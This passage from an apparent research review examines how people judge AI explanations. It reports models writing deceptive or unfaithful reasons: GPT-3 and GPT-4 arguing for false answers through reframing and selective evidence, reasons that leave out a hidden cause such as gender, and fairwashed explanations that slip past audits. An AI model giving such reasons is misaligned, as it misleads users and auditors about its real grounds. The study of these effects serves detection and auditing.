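An unpopular verdict made people report more errors in all explanations, including sound ones, but didn't make them much better at telling sound reasoning from flawed. They reported contradictions 51 percentage points more often than they reported errors in sound explanations when the verdict was popular, and 55 points more often when it was unpopular. For omissions, the difference was 27 points with a popular verdict and 21 with an unpopular one. Some of what looks like careful reading is therefore disagreement with the conclusion. A loan officer who likes an applicant will probably find fault with the reasoning for a refusal whether or not it is flawed, and may accept equally flawed reasoning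 for an approval.

Wording also affects how often readers report errors. Park and colleagues prepared hedged versions of the explanations, with words like "might", and confident ones, with words like "definitely". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. These rates seem to include the sound explanations, because the average rate for the three kinds of flawed explanation alone is 58%. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the researchers found that a confident tone reduced detection most for omissions.

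In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people an AI system's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answers were correct, but half of the explanations contained a mistake. One explanation placed Miami in California but on the Atlantic, and therefore not on the West Coast. People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. A confident tone also affected their decisions.

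Accepting a correct answer despite a bad explanation isn't necessarily careless, since a reader may already know the answer, such as where Miami is. The effect of the system's stated confidence is more troubling. People accepted 96% of answers when the explanation ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt. That sentence contained no evidence about the question, but it affected acceptance more than the mistake in the explanation did.

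### What a reported error is worth

Suppose 30% of a bank's explanations omit something important and the rest are sound. If loan officers detect omissions as well as Park's participants did, 1,000 explanations will divide like this:

| | Officer reports an error | Officer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits something important | 118 | 182 | 300 |
| Sound | 109 | 591 | 700 |
| **Total** | **227** | **773** | **1,000** |

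Only 118 of the 227 reports (52%) are correct, and 182 of the 773 explanations that pass (24%) are flawed. An officer's approval therefore lowers the chance of a hidden omission only from 30% to 24%. If the bank sent every reported explanation to an expert, it would pay for 227 reviews, find 118 flaws and miss 182.

Contradictions are easier for readers to notice. With the same 30% rate, 66% of the flaws they reported would be real, and 14% of the explanations they didn't flag would be flawed.

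The 30% is an assumption, and how likely a report is to be right depends heavily on it. If only 15% of explanations omitted something important, fewer than a third of the reports would be right, because there would be more sound explanations to report by mistake. Park and colleagues also looked for errors in untampered explanations from six models and found that omissions were the most common kind. They put omissions at roughly 56% to 68%, but this is probably a share of the errors, not of all explanations, since they give an overall error rate of 23% for one of the models, GPT-5.2.

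These calculations may also overstate how well ordinary readers notice flaws. Park's participants had one explanation to judge and were asked directly whether it contained an error, whereas a loan officer with forty files to review gets no such prompt.

### Missing steps and missing causes

The step that Park and colleagues deleted left a gap in the argument. An unfaithful explanation often omits a cause of the answer instead, and the argument can be complete without it. A reader who checked GPT-3.5's reasons for choosing a nurse line by line would have found no missing step, because gender helped produce the answer but was not part of the argument.

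The 39.4% detection rate therefore probably overstates how often readers would notice that a self-explanation has left out the real reason. Sometimes the text contains no clue, as with the traces Arcuschin and colleagues collected for pairs of opposite questions. A user normally asks only one of the two questions, so she has no second answer to compare with the first.

### Knowing which sentences mattered

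In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell how one part of a reasoning trace affects another. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, had produced for simple maths problems, deleted only one sentence, and had the model write a later sentence again. They had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

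In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. Partway through the trace comes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it:

- **A:** a remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
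- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** a remark about understanding the components

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, but without C it instead wrote a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find".

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 such questions, and the best scorers earned a bonus. They were shown how the later sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing. On average they answered 29% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a scientific background and frequent users of AI did no better, and taking longer over a question didn't help.

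Readers often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. They scored 20.9% on the Qwen traces, which is worse than guessing, so their assumptions about how the text worked led them away from the right answer. They scored 37.8% on the DeepSeek traces.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in a trace differs from the process that produced it. Their results support this for the step from one sentence to another, but they don't show that readers misjudge what determined the answer, because the experiment measured changes in a later sentence and not in the final result. Without C, the model would presumably still have worked out that James runs 540 metres a week, but in a different order. Both models had solved every test problem correctly, and the problems were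 easy enough that a change of wording along the way would rarely change the answer.

Deleting one sentence at a time also hides the influence of information that is available to the model elsewhere. Sentence B gives the length of each sprint, but that length was still available in the original question. The test therefore counts B as having no influence, although the model needed the figure. A participant who chose B correctly identified information that the model used, even though removing the sentence would not have changed the text.

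A test closer to a loan officer's problem would delete a sentence about the applicant's postcode from the model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and compare the new recommendation with the original. It would also have to remove the postcode from the application, or the model could read it there.

Readers often disagree about which steps in a model's reasoning are important. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people which step in an explanation led most directly to the answer. Across six ways of presenting the reasoning, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. Several steps may have been reasonable choices, but a bank couldn't rely on two officers to take the same reason from the same explanation.

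### What users think they are reading

These difficulties matter more because many people seem to treat a self-explanation as a record of what the model did, and not only as an argument for its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, and interviewed them. Nine thought its responses somewhat faithfully described how it had reached its answers. Four of them thought so because of its step-by-step working, and two because of its links to sources.

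Three participants firmly disagreed. One of them said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Kim and colleagues write that the belief was especially common among people who knew little about language models, but their list of participants barely supports this. Five of the eight people with less knowledge held it, as did four of the eight with more. The sample is far too small to show how common the belief is among users generally, but it shows that people who understand the technology can hold it too.

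One of Sun's participants said that the reasoning shows "if the answer it provided is hiding any context". Others used it to check whether the system had considered what they would have considered themselves. That is a sensible way to judge an argument, but it assumes that the text includes everything the model considered.

Readers may judge explanations differently when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting help with headlines from AI assistants. The researchers had instructed the model to misstate its reasons in some of the explanations. When participants rated the responses one at a time, they trusted those with false explanations as much as the others. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower.

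This is close to the comparison that the experiments with placebic and random explanations mostly lacked, but it doesn't prove that people can recognise an unfaithful explanation. Nobody checked whether the supposedly honest explanations were faithful. A model that has to invent a false reason may produce an odd one, and participants could have ranked it lower because it was odd. Ranking forces people to put one response above another even when they trust both, and participants didn't have to act on their rankings. Ordinary users also see one explanation at a time, as participants did in the part of the study where they didn't notice the false ones.

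### What helps readers

Several teams have tried to make errors easier to find by changing the layout. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people ten solutions each to primary-school maths problems. Some read the reasoning as ordinary text, while others used interactive versions with colours marking each quantity and a summary of the problem alongside.

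| Format | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

This is the clearest improvement in any of these studies, and it didn't take readers extra time. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error. If participants saw the same mix, someone who called every solution wrong would have caught all the errors and been right 90% of the time. Where most explanations are sound, better error detection is worth much less if false alarms also rise.

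*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a format that divides a model's reasoning into self-contained steps that readers can check separately, with links showing which steps depend on which. Half the solutions were right and half were wrong. The 80 participants found this format easier to use and more useful than ordinary text, but it showed no benefit for judging solutions. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it, compared with 68% for ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people who used the new format seem to have recognised any wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text.

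Length may explain why the two studies' results conflict. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning, whereas Schröppel's self-contained steps had to repeat their context, making the explanations about three times as long. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure.

Lim and colleagues compared six formats for presenting reasoning from GPT-5. They put a single mistake into some of the explanations and asked people to find it.

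| Format | People who liked it best (of 50) | False alarms on sound explanations | Mistakes correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 7 | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0 | 12.5% | 73.2% |

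Plans were the most popular format but among the worst for finding mistakes. Plain text did best on both measures and was rated easiest to understand. However, only two more people preferred plans than preferred plain text. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each participant judged each format only once in this task, and only some of those explanations were sound. For example, 7.7% is 2 out of 26 and 19.2% is 5 out of 26. The difference between locating 57% of mistakes and 95% is harder to attribute to chance.

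The studies agree that people's opinion of a format poorly predicts how well they will check reasoning with it. A company that chose a format by asking its customers which they preferred could easily pick a worse one. The same could happen with the persuasive route-planning agents.

Sources and visible contradictions can also help readers notice errors. In a second study by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. When the system gave a wrong answer with an explanation, people accepted it 82.8% of the time without links to sources and 76.9% of the time with them. Most participants (189) never opened a link. On questions where the system was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be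 more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of this difference.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent ones, even though the contradictions were visible on the screen. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. When asked to look for errors, Park's participants reported roughly 70% of contradictions, which suggests that the request itself may help.

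A more specific question might help further. Park and colleagues gave language models the same explanations to check. The models found 31% of the omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the question described the types of error to look for, with no increase in false alarms. A question that focused on omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then found fault with half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues did not test the more specific questions on human readers.

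A system can also present objections to its own answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of answers people judge correct that are actually wrong. The rate was lowest among people who read about both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. It was 41.9% among those who saw reasoning traces and 43.6% among those who saw summaries of the traces. Each group had only 25 people, but they had something to gain from judging correctly, unlike participants in many such studies.

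All of these aids help readers judge whether an answer or an argument is sound, but none would have revealed that gender influenced GPT-3.5's choice of nurse. Asking the model to say more probably wouldn't have revealed it either. When Kim's 16 participants sent ChatGPT follow-up prompts, they changed only 3 of their 47 answers. Swapping the candidates' genders did reveal the influence. A chatbot user can run a similar test by changing one detail and asking several times in fresh conversations, but she has to suspect the right detail first.

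## What convincing reasons for false answers do to belief

Someone who misses the flaw in an explanation may still doubt the answer it supports. To measure how much a convincing reason adds to belief in a false answer, researchers have to show people the same answer with and without the reason, then compare how much they believe it.

### What a reason adds to a false verdict

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI fact-checks of news headlines with and without reasons. Each of 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI fact-checker labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the label alone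 or the label with a reason.

The reasons came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. To get a false one, the researchers had it complete "This is TRUE because" for a false headline, or "This is FALSE because" for a true one. They kept the reasons that were most relevant and least repetitive. The paper gives an imaginary example in which a chatbot defends the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by saying that two processes, lyophilization and chromatography, produce greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers use both processes, so a reader who looked them up would find part of the reason confirmed.

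The coefficients in the paper's regression imply these average ratings after people had seen the verdict:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, correctly labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrongly labelled true | 2.39 | **2.64** |
| True headline, correctly labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrongly labelled false | 2.61 | **2.36** |

Most of the change in belief came from the wrong label itself. On a scale from 1 to 5, a wrong label with no reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, compared with a correct label. Adding a reason moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction. Even with a reason, the average participant thought the false headlines were more likely false than true. Belief in true headlines fell below the midpoint of 3 with or without a reason.

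The paper reports an interaction coefficient of 0.72 for the extra effect on true headlines compared with false ones. This coefficient does not measure how much belief in true headlines fell.

Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding a reason had no significant effect. Perhaps people had so little information to judge by that the label alone had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

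Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings by 0.29 to 0.40 points more after reading the deceptive ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference has a simpler explanation. Someone who first rates a false headline 2 can move only one point towards "definitely false" but three points towards "definitely true", so an honest explanation has less room to change the rating.

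*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also included a group that saw no explanation. The participants were high-school graduates who judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

The paper gives each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures determine the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

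wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

With no explanation, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The rates reported directly in the paper differ from the recalculated ones by little more than a percentage point. The last column shows false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
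|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Justification of the answer | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest with no explanation, yet the paper concludes that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased it compared with no explanation. Traces made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong, and their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4%.

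The concern about one-sided justifications has more support, since people who read them accepted about five more wrong answers in every hundred. But each group of 25 people judged wrong answers only 100 times in total, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even the gap of about 11 points between one-sided justifications and arguments for and against could be due to chance.

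People's views of these explanations are more worrying than their accuracy in judging the answers. They said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer for 83.0% of the justifications and 56.5% of the traces. But the answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, had made up the justifications afterward. People also accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

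### Relying on the explanation

A small average effect could hide a large one among people who base their judgement on the explanation. *When AI Persuades* looked at these people separately. Its 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI system's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. They said they based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation, for right and wrong answers alike.

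| What people said they relied on | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who relied on a persuasive explanation and people who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers almost equally, but those who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers much more. The paper nevertheless infers that prior knowledge offers some protection against wrong answers, whereas people who rely on a persuasive explanation can't detect them.

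Part of that difference comes from how the comparison sorts the ratings. Someone who recognises a right answer will probably rate it highly and credit her own knowledge. Her rating then counts in the second row, which leaves the ratings of people who were less sure in the first. Across all the ratings, whatever people said they relied on, trust averaged about 4.38 for wrong answers and 4.75 for right ones. This gap is still small, but it is six times as large as the one in the first row.

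Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so the results can't show whether people would have trusted the wrong answers less without them. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the experiment when they warn that convincing explanations may reduce people's ability to detect errors. Testing for that effect would require a comparison group like those in the headline and exam studies.

The subject of the question made a bigger difference:

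| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions (3.69 against 4.98), but slightly more on hard questions. This suggests that people judged an answer well when they could check it themselves, and otherwise relied on how good the explanation sounded.

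The medical result is alarming, but the participants were not doctors. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor recognises the reasoning as flawed, and they want studies to collect ratings from both. The result is still relevant to patients who ask chatbots about their symptoms, since they are usually laypeople too.

### What makes a false reason convincing

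Language models can argue for a wrong answer without saying much that is false. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and a wrong answer, and told them to convince an audience that the answer was right. In one problem, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. The first described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second described two boys throwing pebbles into water.

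The second sentence clearly follows from the first. When told to defend the answer "neutral", GPT-4 argued that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes and the path. This is true, but it addresses whether the sentence is a complete summary rather than whether it follows. Ajwani and colleagues call this reframing and found it in more than 90% of the explanations for problems of this type.

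The models had to defend the second-best answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. Depending on the model, 67% to 79% of the explanations used evidence selectively, and 79% to 90% emphasized the answer's advantages over the alternatives. The instructions account for some of this, because they told the models to call the answer "definitely correct" and give a reason against every other option. Another language model identified the strategies, and the researchers did not count them in explanations of correct answers. They expect models to use the same strategies there. If they do, readers can't treat the strategies as signs of a false answer.

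Online raters scored how convincing each second-best answer was before and after they read the explanation, choosing 1, 3 or 5.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large, and even that one is hard to interpret. The "before" scores should be about equal, because raters had not yet seen any explanation, but the scores for GPT-4 started 0.7 points below the others. After reading GPT-4's arguments, raters still found the answers less convincing than the other raters had before reading any.

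*When AI Persuades* systematically varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of explanations written by a model. Citations and statistics produced more trust than a plain conceptual reason in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally produced more than flattery or sympathy. Wrong answers benefited most from explanations that combined step-by-step reasoning, citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. With this combination, wrong answers got 0.91 points more trust than right ones.

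The exact ranking is less certain than the general pattern. The design allowed 126 combinations, so each received an average of about 65 ratings, only about 16 of them for right answers. Much of the order is probably due to chance. For example, equations and proofs appear in five of the ten most persuasive combinations and in all ten of the least persuasive.

The models that Ajwani and colleagues tested appealed to authority in at most 5% of their explanations, even though the models were told to be convincing. So a model told only to be convincing may not use appeals to authority, the evidence that lay readers trust most, but someone who wants to deceive those readers can ask the model to include them.

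False explanations were slightly less persuasive when their logic was invalid. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if its reason could be true without making the verdict true. Wrong verdicts with invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than wrong verdicts with valid ones. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, which might help against badly constructed explanations but won't help against a valid argument from a false premise. For example, "Everyone in this district defaults, and she lives in this district, so she will default" is valid, and a loan officer can reject it only if they know the district's default rate.

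### Who is most affected

Danry and colleagues looked for traits that protect people from false verdicts and found little. They gave participants three puzzles that tempt people to answer without thinking. Those who scored well were no more resistant to false verdicts, whether or not the verdicts came with reasons.

People who reported more trust in the AI fact-checker were swayed more by its wrong verdicts. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so being persuaded may have raised people's trust, rather than trust making them easier to persuade. A false reason had no greater effect on people who reported more trust than on others.

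Participants also rated their own knowledge of each headline's topic. When the fact-checker correctly labelled a false headline false, those who claimed more knowledge believed the headline less. When it wrongly labelled the headline true and gave a reason, they believed it about as much as everyone else. The coefficients support only this conclusion, which is weaker than the paper's suggestion that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be even more susceptible to false reasons.

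In *When AI Persuades*, age and education made more difference. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers 0.14 points more than wrong ones, compared with 1.07 points more for those aged 65 and over, though the older group was small. The gap was 0.19 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.56 for those whose highest degree was a bachelor's.

The paper also lists people who strongly trusted AI beforehand among the most vulnerable. They rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, higher than other groups did. But they rated right answers 5.78, and by the size of that gap, the measure that makes older people look discerning, they were the most discerning group. Which measure matters depends on the use. For a patient deciding whether to act on a wrong diagnosis, it is the rating of wrong answers, because she sees only one answer.

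### Wrong reasons for right answers

A false reason can also do harm when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who identified the architectural styles of buildings. Participants worked with no AI, with AI advice alone, with advice and correct explanations, or with advice and incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice. Participants later classified buildings without help.

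People who had seen incorrect explanations did worse when they worked alone. They had learned false rules for telling the styles apart, which also showed in their accounts of how they decided. Incorrect explanations also lowered performance during the assisted stage, even though the advice itself was correct. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect.

This kind of harm is hard to notice because checking the answers doesn't reveal it. Suppose a trainee loan officer works with a model that correctly refuses applicants who would have defaulted. The real warning sign is heavy borrowing, but the explanations always cite a short time in the current job. Every refusal she checks proves justified, which seems to confirm the explanations. When she later decides cases on her own, she will refuse reliable people who have just changed jobs and approve people who are deep in debt.

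The explanations in the architecture study were wrong about buildings, which is different from being unfaithful to the model. An explanation can misstate how a model recognised a Gothic church but still describe Gothic churches correctly and teach a student something true. If the model recognised the style from a tourist sign in the photograph, a faithful explanation would mention the sign and teach the student nothing about architecture. Anyone who uses AI explanations to teach people therefore has to check that they are right about the subject, even if they are known to be faithful.

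### Lasting effects and real decisions

Adding reasons to false answers had a modest effect in studies that compared answers with and without them. The effect was a quarter of a point for headlines and not significant for trivia. For one-sided justifications of exam answers it was about five percentage points, which may be due to chance. The difference was much bigger in the route-choice experiment, but the agent that gave no explanation also differed in other ways. GPT-3 wrote the reasons in the headline study, and newer models can probably write more convincing ones, so the effect for headlines may be larger today.

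These studies provide little evidence on how long the effects last. Danry and colleagues recorded belief immediately after the verdict and list repeated exposure over time as a question for future research. The architecture study did test people after they had stopped using the AI, and the harm was still there. A learned false rule may last longer than belief in a single false headline, because people apply the rule each time they do the task.

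*When AI Persuades* measured trust across 40 questions. Participants' trust in an answer barely depended on whether the previous one had been right. Trust fell by only about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points from start to finish, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

The paper also reports that trust fell to about 2 after people had detected ten wrong answers in a row, and interprets this as gradual erosion. But it counts an error as "detected" whenever someone gives a trust rating of 1 to 3. Only a very distrustful person would give ten such ratings in a row, and she would probably rate the eleventh answer low too. The result may mainly show that some people are more suspicious than others.

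Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid participants answering questions that didn't matter to them. An exception is a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 real entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with reasons.

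According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article on the findings, recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions. Adding reasons made the screeners more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong, without improving their decisions. Nobody had designed these reasons to mislead, so the result is closer to ordinary office use than the experiments with deliberately false explanations are.

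This is a good argument for leaving reasons out for screeners who have many entries to assess, when the only aim is a better decision, but not for withholding them from people whose entries were rejected, who need a reason before they can object.

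## What auditors and software can detect

A rejected applicant who gets a false reason will probably object to the wrong thing unless someone finds out that the reason is false. Whether they can find out depends on what they can see. The applicant has one letter, while a consumer group may collect hundreds. An auditor may be able to send the model any input, and a few people can examine the model's internals.

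### A single letter

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions with a club bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't admit it, and will instead give a reason they are likely to accept, such as the wrong shoes.

A bank can automate misleading explanations. Suppose its model refuses a 62-year-old with an income of 28,000 because of her age. Before writing to her, the bank looks for a rule that ignores age but would also refuse her, such as "refuse anyone with an income under 30,000", and gives that as the explanation. She can check that her income is under 30,000 and that the rule leads to a refusal, and the letter passes both checks even though her age was the real reason.

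Le Merrer and Trédan prove that there is always a rule that ignores age and still refuses this applicant. In the extreme case, it refuses only her. Half of all possible rules that ignore age would work, because each has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two refuses her. Most would look absurd in a letter, but the paper also gives a quick way to make sensible ones. If the model is a decision tree, the bank can delete the questions about age and join up the rest of the path that led to her refusal.

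Nobody can detect this lie from a single letter, not even an expert in lending or AI. The proof even assumes that the bank is fairly cooperative and gives only reasons that are true of the applicant and fit the decision. A vague letter gives the applicant even less to check.

### Comparing letters

A younger applicant, identical in every other respect, applies to the same bank:

| | Older applicant | Younger applicant |
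|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | 35 |
| Income | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Job, savings, debts and so on | Same | Same |
| Decision | Refused | Accepted |
| Reason in the letter | Income under 30,000 | Steady job |

Each letter looks plausible on its own, but comparing them shows that the stated reason for refusal is false. If an income under 30,000 meant refusal, the bank would have refused the younger applicant too. If the bank used the same model for both applicants, only age can explain the different decisions.

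The two applicants must match on everything else, because if the younger one had more savings, the bank could reply that the savings made up for his low income. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore define an "incoherent pair" as two people who are alike in every feature the bank may legitimately use but get different decisions. They prove that a model has such a pair exactly when its decisions depend on a forbidden feature. An auditor who finds a pair has therefore proved that the model uses a forbidden feature, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The test also can't detect proxies that count as legitimate features, such as postcode used in place of race.

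Such pairs are hard to find among real applicants. Suppose a form has ten legitimate features, each with four equally common and unrelated answers. Two random applicants would match on all ten about one time in a million. If 1,000 applicants pooled their letters, they could compare 499,500 pairs and would expect about half a match on average. A matching pair would also have to differ in age and get different decisions.

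An auditor could compare people who are similar instead of identical. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many cases the auditor would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold, for example "the bank refuses people with finances like yours". The explanation is acceptable if the rule gives the same decision as the model for nearly everyone in the region. The auditor gets a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each, and estimates what share of the explanations are unacceptable.

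To check an explanation, an auditor needs data on other people in the region it covers. If that region contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will include an average of 0.1 of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The theorem applies to yes-or-no decisions based on continuous data, when the auditor wants a fairly precise estimate (tolerances below 1/48).

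The regions that explanations cover can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives a different answer on the middle one. A linear explanation for any point on the outer sphere either is wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features. That limit is a third of the data with two features, one case in 19,683 with ten, and about one in 1.2 billion with twenty.

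This example is contrived, and the theorem describes the worst case. But the paper's positive result is demanding too. It guarantees a successful audit with a number of cases that grows as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here γ is the error rate at which an explanation becomes unacceptable, ε₁ is the leeway in applying that threshold, and ε₂ is the leeway in the final estimate. If λ is 1% and the other three are all 10%, the sum is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

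Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. Their conclusion is convincing for images and for models with many features. For data with few features, they accept that one existing method, which specifies the region each explanation applies to, can produce explanations that an auditor can check. Their results don't cover SHAP, whose scores don't correspond to any clear region.

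Even passing such an audit would not be enough, because an explanation can match the model's decisions in every real case and still omit the only feature the model uses. The explanation "reject if income is low" can do this for the Northside model.

#### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

If a bank publishes one surrogate for all its applicants, an auditor can test the same rules on every case, which makes the job much easier. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, propose comparing the surrogate's fidelity across groups. In the earlier example with groups of 900 and 100, the misleading surrogate had 98% fidelity overall, but 100% in the large group and 80% in the small one. An honest surrogate with random errors would have about the same fidelity in both.

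Shamsabadi and colleagues found that differences of this kind were significantly larger in surrogates built to mislead than in honest ones. Their software, FRAUD-Detect, still worked against an adversary who knew about it and tried to evade it. The example suggests how evasion would make a surrogate less faithful overall. To bring the large group's fidelity down to 80% as well, the bank would have to misstate another 180 decisions, which would lower overall fidelity from 98% to 80%.

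To compare how well a surrogate fits different groups, the auditor needs the model's real decisions and each person's group. An honest surrogate may also fit a small group worse because it had fewer examples to learn from, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof of fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues had expected detection to be difficult in practice, because misleading surrogates work about as well on new people and often on other models. Comparing groups partly avoids this difficulty, since it doesn't depend on the surrogate failing on new cases.

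### Sending the model test cases

An auditor who can query the model freely can invent matching applicants instead of searching for real ones. She submits an application, changes only the age, and submits it again.

Le Merrer and Trédan tried this on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad risk. They took 50 customers the networks had not seen and swapped in the other customers' values for four sensitive features, one at a time and all together. The last column below gives *n*, the number of pairs an auditor would need to test for a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair. It comes from the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.01, where *p* is the share of decisions that changed.

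| Feature swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
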